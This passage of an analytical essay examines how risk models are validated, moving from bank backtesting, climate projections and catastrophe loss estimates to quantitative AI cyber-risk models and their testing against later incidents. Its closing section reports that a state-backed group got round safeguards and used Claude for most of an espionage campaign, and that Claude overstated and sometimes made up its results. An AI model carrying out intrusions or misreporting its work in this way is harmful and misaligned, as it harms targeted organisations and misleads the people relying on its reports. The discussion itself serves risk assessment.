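Suppose a bank had 11 exceptions in 250 days, eight of them in March 2020. On the scale then in force, its multiplier would be 4. Without those eight, it would have three exceptions and a multiplier of 3, so this part of its capital requirement would fall by a quarter. The statistical evidence against the model would change even more, because a correct model would have 11 or more exceptions in fewer than one year in 10,000 and three or fewer in about 76% of years.

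The main argument for the exclusion is its effect on markets. A bank's value-at-risk rises in a crisis anyway, as large price movements enter the data. If the capital multiplier rises too, the bank needs more capital when it is hardest to raise, so it may sell assets into a falling market and deepen the fall. Eight exceptions in one month also have a common cause, so they are much weaker evidence against the model than eight independent ones. In addition, a 99% estimate based on ordinary trading was not meant to predict a pandemic.

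However, the estimate is meant for bad days, and removing them can hide a model's failures. A model with a true exception rate of 0.5% on 240 calm days and 30% on ten turbulent ones would average 1.2 exceptions on the calm days and three on the turbulent ones, or 4.2 for the year, compared with 2.5 for a correct model. Without the turbulent days, the model looks too cautious, even though it performs badly on the days when the bank most needs it. Nobody removed the unusually quiet days of 2017 from the count, although they had made the models look better.

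The legal condition is also hard to apply. Many value-at-risk models estimate tomorrow's risk from price movements over the past year or more, so after a calm 2019 their estimates were low and rose too slowly. Supervisors must either treat this slowness as a deficiency and refuse most of the banks that use such models, or excuse the fault that Christoffersen's test for clustered exceptions was designed to find.

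I'd separate the two uses of the count.

Regulators can reasonably decide, as a matter of policy, that a bank shouldn't hold more capital in a crisis, but the excluded days still count when judging whether its model worked. The EU article changed only the multiplier, so a bank could still record all 11 exceptions. If the bank publishes "three exceptions, with eight excluded" rather than only the three, readers can judge both the policy and the model.

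### Two scores for an old climate projection

A projection can be wrong because of the model or because of its inputs. Climate models can't predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so modellers have to assume it. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) therefore used two methods to score 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007.

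The raw score compares the projected warming with the warming that followed. The corrected score first divides each warming figure by its forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. Two invented projections show how the scores can disagree. Suppose forcing actually grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade and the world warmed by 0.2°C per decade, or 0.5°C for each watt per square metre.

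| | Assumed forcing per decade | Projected warming per decade | Warming per watt | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection A | 0.6 watts | 0.30°C | 0.50°C | 50% too high | exact |
| Projection B | 0.3 watts | 0.20°C | 0.67°C | exact | 33% too high |

Projection A has the right physics but assumes the wrong emissions. Projection B gets the right temperature only because its two errors cancel, and it would get the temperature wrong if emissions followed a different path.

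Ten of the 17 real projections were consistent with observations on the raw score, and 14 were after Hausfather and colleagues corrected for the difference between projected and actual forcing. The best-known projection that improved is the middle scenario that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. It projected about 50% too much warming, largely because it assumed more methane and ozone-depleting gases than the atmosphere received. Countries had agreed to restrict the ozone-depleting gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. After the correction, the projection was consistent with observations.

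The raw score is the right one for somebody who planned a sea wall in 1988 around that scenario, because whether the wall is high enough depends on the temperature, whatever caused it. The corrected score is better for somebody who wants to use a model to compare emissions policies, since they would take the inputs from each policy.

The correction depends on estimates of the actual forcing, and the cooling from aerosols is especially uncertain. A wide range of possible forcings makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent, so some of the rise from ten to 14 consistent projections could come from a more lenient test. Anyone who corrects inputs after the fact should correct them for every projection, including those that matched on the raw score, because correcting only the failures can improve the results of projections like A without revealing the errors in ones like B.

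### Loss estimates two weeks after a storm

Insurers face the same problem when they judge a catastrophe model by its estimate for a storm that has just struck. Vendors usually publish these estimates within a week or two. They may map the storm's winds or water depths and run the map through the model, or suggest similar storms from the model's catalogue and let insurers look up the losses. The second method is quick, but the real storm can be quite different from anything in the catalogue.

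Imelda Powers of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter explains in *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019) why early loss estimates are poor evidence about a model. Wind and water measurements are sparse at that stage and often conflict. Survey teams can't reach every site or see damage inside buildings, so they tend to miss losses.

The official strength of a storm can change after the event. Guy Carpenter gives the example of Hurricane Michael, which struck Florida in October 2018 with estimated winds of 155 miles per hour. Six months later, the National Hurricane Center raised the estimate to 160. If damage rises with, say, the sixth power of wind speed, this 3% increase raises the estimated loss by 21%. Even a perfect damage model would have underestimated the loss by 17% if it had used the October wind speed.

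An early estimate tests the vulnerability curves, the record of insured buildings and the vendor's skill at reconstructing a storm from sparse data, all at once. Like the modellers' projection after Hurricane Andrew, it does not test the modelled frequency of storms.

Guy Carpenter found that AIR's and RMS's estimates for US hurricanes were below the final loss more often than above it, whereas poor data alone would produce errors in both directions. Powers attributes some of the shortfall to things the models leave out, such as landslides or damage to boats, and much of the rest to damage that nobody can see in the first weeks. She argues that updating the models can't fix the second problem. Even if she's right, a bias that persists for years is predictable, so a vendor could correct its early estimates for it. If the vendor doesn't, those estimates deserve a low score even if the underlying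 model is sound.

RMS also warns its customers against using early estimates for validation, and recommends waiting until it has reconstructed the storm properly. This is equivalent to the corrected climate score, except that the test is not fully independent. Guy Carpenter explains that vendors fill gaps in the reconstructed wind map using observed damage and insurers' claims, so the model may be tested on claims that helped make the map. The reconstruction is also tailored to one storm, while the model generates its simulated storms by a general procedure, so a good match is little evidence about the simulated storms. A fairer test would use the buildings insured on the day and a wind map made only from instrument readings.

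Modellers often use current buildings to model an old event, which can change the result. When Verisk modelled the 2008 Midwest flood with 2019 buildings, the modelled losses for Iowa fell short of the adjusted claims. Its researchers point out that owners had since demolished or moved some of the flooded houses, and aerial photographs of Cedar Rapids support this. But if people also left the flood plain in places where the modelled losses matched the claims, a correct model should have fallen short there too.

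The choice of storms also affects these scores. Intelligent Insurer's *The accuracy of risk models is assessed in new JLT Re report* (2018) summarises a study of loss estimates for significant hurricanes since 2004. The estimates were good for conventional hurricanes and worse for severe or unusual ones. A vendor could truthfully report high accuracy for conventional storms, but insurers buy the models largely for the severe or unusual ones. It is also easiest to classify a storm as unusual after its estimate has missed, which could inflate the score for conventional storms.

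### When the observations are wrong

The recorded outcome against which a model is tested can also be wrong. The estimated loss from hailstorms in northern Italy rose from $2.2 billion to nearly $6 billion (Schneidmiller, 2025). A model that gave $4 billion would have looked 82% too high against the first estimate and about a third too low against the later one. An accuracy figure for a recent disaster should therefore be reported with the date of the loss estimate as well as the date of the model.

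Two records of losses from the same storms can also differ. Property Claim Services, which supplies the standard US record, collects losses from a sample of insurers and scales them up. Florida's insurance regulator asked nearly all insurers for their residential losses from the 2004 and 2005 hurricanes, and RMS compared the two records.

| Hurricane | Property Claim Services | Florida regulator | Difference |
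|---|---|---|---|
| Charley | $7.65 billion | $10.24 billion | +34% |
| Frances and Jeanne | $8.69 billion | $13.78 billion | +59% |
| Ivan | $5.04 billion | $2.66 billion | −47% |
| Wilma | $10.91 billion | $7.70 billion | −29% |
| Katrina (Florida only) | $0.59 billion | $0.56 billion | −5% |
| Dennis | $0.79 billion | $0.24 billion | −70% |
| Total | $33.67 billion | $35.18 billion | +4% |

A model that reproduced the regulator's figures perfectly would still differ from the usual record by 4% in total and by as much as 70% for a single storm, so nobody could tell from the usual record alone that the model was perfect.

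Adjusting old losses to present values involves further choices. RMS defended its $13.1 billion average against a published estimate of $10 billion in 2005 terms. The same study had used a factor of about 1.5 to bring losses from 1999 to 2005, so RMS applied a similar factor for 2005 to 2011 and got $15 billion. This moved the model's average from 31% above the estimate to 13% below it. But house prices boomed in the first six years and fell sharply in the second six, so 1.5 is probably too high for 2005 to 2011.

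Dusseau and colleagues multiplied old flood claims by the growth in policies, consumer prices and house prices. If the house prices weren't already adjusted for inflation, this counts inflation twice, and consumer prices rose about 4.5-fold between 1978 and 2022. For its own comparison, Verisk tried two methods of adjusting past losses and rejected one because it inflated losses implausibly in some zip codes. Verisk reports that its model matched observed losses better with the new method and a new database of buildings. It had a sound reason for choosing that method, but part of the improvement came from changing the observed losses rather than the flood model.

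The most instructive measurement error is the one that made hazard maps for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France seem to predict too much shaking. As described earlier, much of the gap came from the equations that convert the mapped acceleration into intensity. A widely used one from 1999, with the acceleration a in centimetres per second squared, is:

intensity = 3.66 × log₁₀(a) − 1.66

A mapped level of 40% of gravity is 392 cm/s², which converts to an intensity of 7.8. Researchers fit the conversion equations to ordinary recordings, so the equations describe the usual intensity at a given acceleration. But the levels on hazard maps often depend on rare cases in which the ground shakes much harder than is normal for an earthquake of that size and distance. *Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations* (Salditch and Stein, 2024) reports that the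 usual equations can overstate the intensity in those cases by as much as one unit.

One unit of intensity is a large difference, corresponding to nearly doubling the acceleration in the equation above. For example, if a map correctly implies that 10 of 100 sites should have shaking above intensity 7, then 10 sites do. But if the conversion turns the mapped 7 into an 8, perhaps only two sites will have exceeded it, and the map will seem to greatly overestimate the shaking even though its values are correct.

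Salditch and Stein had good reason to look for a common cause, because the maps for all five places seemed to predict too much shaking, while simulations showed that the shaking should fall above and below the predictions equally often. If the conversion error had hidden a real flaw in the maps, the maps would have matched the records and probably nobody would have checked the equations. Researchers therefore need to check the measurements just as closely when a model does well.

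### What an accuracy figure has to state

A reader can interpret a reported accuracy only if the people who report it also state:

- the version of the model, its freeze date and which of the test events its builders had used or could have seen
- the period and area of the test, when someone chose them, and the score for other reasonable choices
- the rule for including events, with the result before and after any exclusions
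- whether the inputs were forecasts or later measurements, with a score for each where possible
- the source and date of the observations, and every adjustment or conversion made to them
- the benchmark, and the scores that a correct model and a seriously wrong one would be likely to get on the same test

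## What AI risk models predict and which parts have been tested

Hurricane modellers have a century of records and still disagree about how to read them. AI risk modellers have only a few years of records, which often don't show whether an attacker used AI. Several groups have nevertheless begun to build AI risk models that work much like an insurer's hurricane model, but they model an attacker instead of a storm and estimate the loss in dollars.

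Most leading AI companies test what a new system can do, such as breaking into a practice network, and add safeguards if its abilities pass a set level. The tests measure a source of danger, but not how often anyone would use it or what the damage would cost. Murray, Barrett and colleagues want to replace this approach. Their paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to use the test results to estimate the damage.

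### From a test score to a yearly loss

The modellers start with a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyber attacks their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small number that are plausible, common in past records and likely to be affected by AI. They then split the expected yearly loss into four factors:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

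The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step the attacker has to complete, such as entering the network and then stealing the data.

The modellers next estimate the baseline, which is the loss attackers would cause without useful help from AI. They base this estimate on past incidents, crime statistics and case studies, and ask a specialist to review it.

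To add AI, the researchers measure how capable a system is using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to imagine an AI system that can reliably solve that task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full use of that system would be to succeed at a given step. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range.

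Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range of expected losses for each level of AI capability.

In an invented example, an attacker without AI has a 50%, 60%, 80% and 70% chance of getting through each of four steps, respectively, or a 16.8% chance of getting through all four. With AI, the chances are 60%, 70%, 80% and 75%, or 25.2% overall.

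| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 16.8% | 25.2% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected yearly loss | $84 million | $200 million | 2.4 |

No factor rises by more than 50%, but the loss more than doubles. Errors multiply in the same way, so if all four estimates are 20% too high, the estimated loss is about twice what it should be (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

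The simulated range shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss. It doesn't show how much losses vary from one year to the next, as a catastrophe model's simulated years do. One enormous attack could therefore put a real year's losses well outside the range, even if the experts had the average exactly right. Scoring such a model on a single year's losses requires adding that year-to-year variation first.

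### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios and graded attackers from OC1, a hobbyist, to OC5, the most capable states. The last column compares the modelled loss given October 2025 AI to the baseline.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Modelled loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
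| OC1 | Firms with money or valuable data | Phishing and fake business emails | Higher (largest rise) |
| OC2 | The same | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | The same | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a website with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
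| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC5 | Governments and defence firms | Espionage | Lower |

They used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and the best system they considered had solved 55% of them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws, and the best score was 12.5%. They also ran each model for a hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks, and the estimated losses were significantly higher still.

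Neither benchmark tests how well a system can deceive people, although phishing depends on deception and the phishing model shows the largest rise. The estimators had to guess from a system's hacking ability how well it would write deceptive emails.

The two falls are also suspicious. Some estimators thought current AI would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found that the estimators often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower the mean. The curve they fit to quantities such as damage has a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Suppose the baseline damage ranges from $50,000 to $600,000 and is most likely $100,000, which gives a mean of $175,000. An estimator who thinks AI raises the most likely figure to $110,000, but gives a range of only $80,000 to $140,000, produces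 a mean of $110,000. The mean therefore falls by 37%, although the estimator expected AI to make the typical attack more damaging.

Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrative and should not be read as a forecast of real risk levels in the coming years. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help set priorities. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but it makes the models hard to test, because later events can't prove a figure wrong if it wasn't a forecast.

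The models' assumptions also make them hard to test. In their scenarios, every attacker has full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and defenders don't add new defences. If losses rise less than a model's estimate, its builders can attribute the difference to either assumption. A fair test would therefore need to measure how many attackers used AI and how much defences improved, much as correcting the score for a climate projection requires the actual emissions.

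### A network built around a threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) instead ask, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, how close a given AI system brings the world to a level of risk that society shouldn't tolerate. They want an answer that could trigger a decision, such as limiting the system's release.

Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. They want to link capabilities, attackers' habits and defences in one network, and they illustrate the idea with phishing. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one attack.

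Suppose a network with two variables starts with a 50% chance that criminals have an AI that writes highly convincing messages. If they do, the chance of a surge in phishing this year is 40%, and if they don't, it is 10%. The overall chance of a surge is then 25%. The network can also be used to reason from effect to cause. If a surge happens, the probability that criminals have such an AI rises from 50% to 80%.

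Experts supply many of the numbers in AI risk models where data are short. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving each opinion the weight of a made-up data set, to which researchers can then add real observations. A mapmaker can update an earthquake hazard map in much the same way, by adding real earthquakes to an imaginary record.

The design is more flexible than a chain of steps and can include defences directly, but it needs many more numbers. In the phishing example, the rise in the volume of attacks is a variable with four possible states. If five variables with three states each fed into it, its table would have 243 rows and need 729 probabilities. These networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with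 22 experts, lists both problems among the design's limitations.

The threshold paper mostly describes how validation could be done. Jackson and colleagues say that no objective data sets exist for intolerable risks, and that asking experts whether they broadly agree with a model isn't enough. They suggest checking, for instance, whether the network matches known patterns of attack, whether it omits anything important and whether its output correlates with other measures of risk. These checks could expose a bad model, but a network that passed them all could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

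One of their suggestions is to test whether the network can predict a new incident using only data from before it happened. The AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 could be used this way, but the test would be only pseudo-prospective, because anyone building the network now already knows what happened. For later incidents, the network's operators would have to record its forecast before they enter the event as new data.

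### Three false estimates out of twelve

Modellers have no outcomes to compare their estimates against, so they have looked for other evidence that the estimates are sound. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by asking one cybersecurity expert to check 12 probabilities in a scenario, three of which they had replaced with false values, rewriting the reasons to match. He objected to all three, and in each case his comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one.

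The reviewer did well, but the team had warned him that the scenario might contain deliberate errors, so he was probably more suspicious than an ordinary reviewer would be.

The result also depends on how many of the nine genuine estimates he objected to, just as 81 hits out of 93 earthquakes meant little without the share of territory marked. Someone who objected to three of the 12 estimates at random would catch all three false ones once in 220 tries. Objecting to six at random would catch all three 9% of the time, and objecting to nine would do so 38% of the time.

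Murray and colleagues conclude that their process works as planned, at least for cyber attacks. The experiment supports the narrower claim that this reviewer could tell the team's view of an attack from a distorted one. If he and the team had both learned from the same industry reports, and those reports exaggerated how often attackers succeed, he would have caught the planted errors but accepted the team's overestimate of attackers' success.

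### Human and simulated experts

Estimating the effect of AI takes experts a great deal of time. For ransomware against small firms, each expert had to make 50 estimates, give a range and reasons for each, and then revise them. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part, which was enough for one of the nine models. For the other eight, the modellers used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

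On the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where their figures were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Three of the four factors are quantities, so the gap grows when the model multiplies them. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'.

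Murray and colleagues call the comparison tentatively promising. That seems fair for the probabilities but much too favorable for the total, which is the figure a decision-maker would use.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Both made some odd estimates. One human expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said that it could also solve all the easier ones.

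Earlier checks had looked better. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts could judge how hard the Cybench tasks were, and that their estimates moved in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the target better defended. When the modellers described the same AI systems by their scores on one benchmark and then on the other, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but their estimates could still be consistently too high or too low.

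The estimates also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. The two groups disagreed with each other, which makes the match weaker evidence. Even a match with both groups would not be independent confirmation, because AI systems learn from what human experts write. The four vendors of hurricane models had the same problem when they all worked from largely the same storms. The workshop paper also raises the concern that the AI systems are estimating the danger of systems like themselves.

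### Varying the inputs and testing single steps

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. In a model that multiplies its factors, some limits can be calculated in advance. If attackers already get through a step 85% of the time, AI can't raise the total risk through that step by more than 18%, because 1/0.85 is 1.18. Murray and colleagues therefore didn't ask their experts about such steps. They found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty in the nine models.

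In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest using this kind of analysis as a partial measure of quality. If a large error in one input hardly changes the result, that input matters less. If the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. But the analysis can only vary factors that are in the model, so a model that leaves out defenders could have a stable ranking and still greatly overestimate losses once defenders respond.

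Trials of single steps provide firmer evidence because they compare an estimate with something that happened. In an uplift study, researchers give one group access to an AI system, withhold it from another and set both the same task. Suppose the model predicts that AI raises a novice's chance of completing a step from 20% to 30%. With 100 people in each group, a trial would detect a real difference of that size only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 290 people in each group. The result would cover only one step and one AI system, and criminals may be using a better system by the time the trial ends.

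Some steps in AI risk models cannot be tested in a trial. For example, researchers cannot recruit a few hundred state intelligence officers and measure how well they spy with and without AI.

A good trial can also measure the wrong probability for the model. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half complete each step 20% of the time. A trial that tests everyone on the second step would give a success rate of 50%. But in a real attack, only people who have completed the first step reach the second, and most of them are skilled, so their success rate is 68%. The trial's figure would therefore put the chance of completing both steps at 25%, when the actual chance is 34%. The method correctly asks experts for the probability of success given success at the previous step, so a trial would have to let people attempt the steps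 in order.

Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results of such trials with the model's estimate before adding them to the model, just as the flood team scores its model before refitting it.

### Outcomes that the models exist to prevent

All of these substitutes are weaker than a comparison with real losses. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that for catastrophic AI risks this comparison faces a basic obstacle:

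1. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes.
2. The outcomes that would test these models are catastrophes.
3. The models exist to help prevent those catastrophes.
4. So waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the models.

The argument is sound for rare disasters. Years without a disaster are as weak a test of an AI risk model as they are of a flood model. Suppose a model says that AI raises the rate of devastating attacks on a power grid from one in 50 years to three in 50 years. A decade without an attack would favor the lower rate by only 1.5 to 1, and by then the AI systems in the model would be long out of date.

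Years without an attack can still rule out very high risk estimates. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets a loose upper limit on the baseline risk. Twenty years without a given kind of attack would rule out only rates above 15% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The second step of the argument fails for harms that are already common, such as phishing and ransomware, because we can test whether they are increasing as a model predicts without waiting for a disaster. In the invented example above, attackers succeed 168 times a year without AI and 363 times with it. If attacks are independent, chance would typically move the first number by only about 13 in a year. Three months of complete records would be enough to tell the two rates apart, since we would expect 42 successes at the lower rate and 91 at the higher one.

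Models of these harms are hard to test because the harms are hard to measure. If one victim in ten reports an attack this year and two in ten next year, the count doubles without any change in crime. The workshop paper notes that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, which makes backtesting hard even where records exist, and that vulnerability databases usually don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals start using AI in all their attacks, researchers will also run out of attacks without AI to compare against. It would then be hard to tell whether a doubling of ransomware losses came from AI, a new criminal group or higher ransom demands.

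These problems make it hard to detect a small effect, but not a very large one. Murray and colleagues say that if a model implies AI increases damage tenfold, and consistently collected yearly figures show no effect, that is significant evidence against the model. This would be a stronger commitment if the modellers also stated in advance how widely attackers must have adopted AI for the test to count.

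Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to catastrophic risks, so frequent harms don't contradict their claims. Success at predicting frequent harms would also only partly carry over to catastrophic ones. If a model predicts the number of ransomware attacks well, we learn something about attackers and their methods, but little about the worst attack of the century. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, enormous losses make up much of it, and recommend modelling those losses separately. Seismologists have the same difficulty, since the rule that describes moderate earthquakes fails for the very largest.

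### Capability forecasts that have met their test

The benchmark score is one input that doesn't depend on records of harm, and forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked soon after they are made. In November 2025 and again in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated how fast AI systems were improving at cyber tasks. In May 2026 it reported that new systems had exceeded both trends.

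This is a better test than most in AI because the institute fitted the trends before it had the new results. But the test is small, and a few systems released close together can't show whether growth has become permanently faster or has jumped once. The February estimate was a refit after only three months, so it had little time to build a track record. The result means that attackers may reach a risk model's higher capability levels sooner than expected, but it doesn't change the loss the model gives for each level.

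Other forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes month by month how AI might come to surpass people. When its writers graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development that the scenario places 12 months ahead would take about 18. The writers deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to test, but they graded their own work. The scenario is also a single storyline without probabilities, so nobody can check it as they would a probabilistic forecast, by seeing whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

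In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that did ask for probabilities. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) forecast near-term events and the risk of human extinction by 2100. When the institute checked the near-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For example, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%.

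That one result favors the specialists by almost 4 to 1, but it is among the most surprising in the tournament, and a fair comparison has to use all the questions. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their views about long-term risk, so the short-term record gives no reason to trust the people most worried about extinction more or less than the least worried. With only three years of questions to score, a weak relationship could have gone undetected. Even a strong one would have been indirect evidence, since predicting test scores in 2025 is a different skill from judging what happens to humanity by 2100.

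The ransomware model shows why a correct capability forecast can't validate an estimate of harm. The human and simulated experts started from the same benchmark scores, yet some of their estimates of the added risk differed by more than a factor of ten. If AI systems reached exactly the forecast scores, both groups' estimates would still be possible. Choosing between them requires data on how many criminals use the systems, how often their attacks succeed and how much the victims lose.

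## Testing AI risk models on later incidents

The nine cyber models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 could be tested, unchanged, on the incidents that followed. Each model splits expected loss into attackers, attempts, success and damage, so a tester can score each part separately. The best place to start is the model of ransomware against small firms, the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI.

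### A ransomware model as of December 2025

The scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees and hope for ransoms averaging about $100,000. The most likely values without AI are ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through nine technical steps, with success rates between 50% and 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. About 30% of the victims then pay. The model therefore implies:

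- attempts: 10 × 200 = 2,000 a year
- successful attacks: 2,000 × 6.4% = 128 a year
- ransoms paid: 128 × 30% = 38 a year

The full simulation draws from ranges, so its averages differ somewhat, but these figures are specific enough to compare with a year of incidents.

The ranges are very wide. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 ransomware groups. They estimated that 200 of these have ten members, that 80 of the 200 target firms of this size, that 32 of the 80 use the scenario's form of extortion, and that about ten of the 32 break in by the scenario's route. They gave that last number a plausible range of one to 40. Even if every other value were exactly right, the model would allow for between 13 and about 510 successful attacks a year. A tester would also have to decide which real attacks fit such a narrow scenario, and few incident reports give the size of the group.

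How well the model matches older records depends on how a "group" is defined. In the model, each group has about 13 successes a year. The crews that worked with LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, each hit about three victims a year, and Murray and colleagues estimate about six for a later service called RansomHub. If each crew counts as one ten-person group, the model's figure is two to four times too high. But to calculate the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues assumed three or four successes per person, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten, and the model's figure is less than half that. Neither comparison is a real test, because these records were used to build the model. A tester who didn't fix the definition before the 2026 figures arrived could choose whichever one suited the model.

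### What incidents can score

| Output of the model | Can later incidents score it? | What a tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Partly | A way to recognise groups that split up or change names |
| Attempts per group | Hardly | Records of failed attempts |
| Success at each technical step | Partly | Failed attacks, and the step at which each one failed |
| Share of victims who pay | Yes | Victims who refused as well as victims who paid |
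| Damage per success | Yes, after a delay | Ransom and recovery costs, with the date of each estimate |
| Loss without AI | Not once most attackers use AI | A comparison group |
| Loss with an AI that solves every benchmark task | Only once attackers have one | The abilities of the systems they use |

Attempts are hard to score because there is no agreed definition of one. Murray and colleagues cite a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each person involved by their calculation. Their own model uses 20 per person, lower by a factor of about 8,000, because they count only serious attempts on a chosen victim.

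Success rates have the opposite problem, since failures mostly go unrecorded. At a true success rate of 6.4%, 1,000 attempts produce 64 successes and 936 failures. If the records include three-quarters of the successes and one in 20 of the failures, they contain 48 successes and 47 failures. The apparent success rate is about 51%, about eight times the true rate.

Payment is easier to test, because a victim who refuses to pay still knows about the attack. Suppose a tester has full records for 200 victims and rejects the model's 30% rate if 72 or more paid. This test would wrongly reject a correct model about 4% of the time and detect a rise to 40% about 89% of the time. Payment records would also bear on a disagreement between the simulated experts, who thought AI would hardly affect whether victims pay, and some of the human experts, who thought it could help attackers persuade them. But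 the two groups' final probabilities were close, so telling them apart would take far more than 200 victims.

Damage figures need to state what they are averaged over, such as all attacks or only the victims who paid. LockBit's US victims paid $91 million over about 1,700 attacks, or roughly $53,000 per attack. If only 30% of them paid, the average payment was about $178,000. The scenario's $100,000 is an average over victims who pay, so it should be compared with the $178,000, and on that assumption it is 44% too low. Comparing it with the per-attack figure would make it look nearly twice as high as it should be.

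### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic (2025), in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described how a group that it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude system against about 30 organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The espionage model of Murray and colleagues implies that AI of that period should lower the expected loss from top state attackers, with fewer attackers, fewer attempts, less success and less damage. The campaign looks like an early failure for the model, but the dates make it an awkward test:

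- mid-September 2025: Anthropic detects the campaign
- end of September: Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later plays the simulated experts
- October: Murray and colleagues run their latest simulations
- 13 November: Anthropic makes the campaign public
- December: the models come out

The relevant date is the last one on which news of the campaign could have changed the part of the model under test. The survey of human experts covered only ransomware against small firms, so its date doesn't matter here. The simulated experts gave the espionage estimates after the campaign had begun but before the public knew of it. A human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. If that check ended before Anthropic's announcement, then the campaign, like the levee keeper's logbooks, is old evidence that the builders hadn't seen when they settled those numbers.

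The rest of the model was frozen later, so for the model as a whole the test is at best pseudo-prospective. Murray and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure as evidence that determined attackers can get round safeguards, and so leave out any factor for limited access to AI. The campaign therefore can't also count as independent support for that assumption. The researchers could have changed the espionage estimates in November too, and it is to their credit that they published a result that looked odd given the news.

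The case also only partly matches the scenario. The modelled target is a large defence contractor, whereas Anthropic listed technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies as targets. A tester who counts the campaign because it involved state spies is using a broader scenario than the modelled one.

Even a perfect match would be little evidence of whether AI raised or lowered the risk. One campaign that used AI doesn't show whether AI increased the number of campaigns. If four of the 30 intrusions succeeded, that result would be about four times as likely at a success rate of 10% as at 5%, but it would hardly distinguish 10% from 20%. To learn what AI added, a tester would need the same group's results against similar targets without AI.

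Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign, which suggests that a fixed number of operators could attack more targets. It also found that Claude overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them. The simulated experts had expected AI to hinder skilled attackers for much the same reason. The campaign therefore gives some support to the reasoning behind the predicted fall in attempts, even though it is evidence against the prediction itself.

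### An attacker outside the nine scenarios

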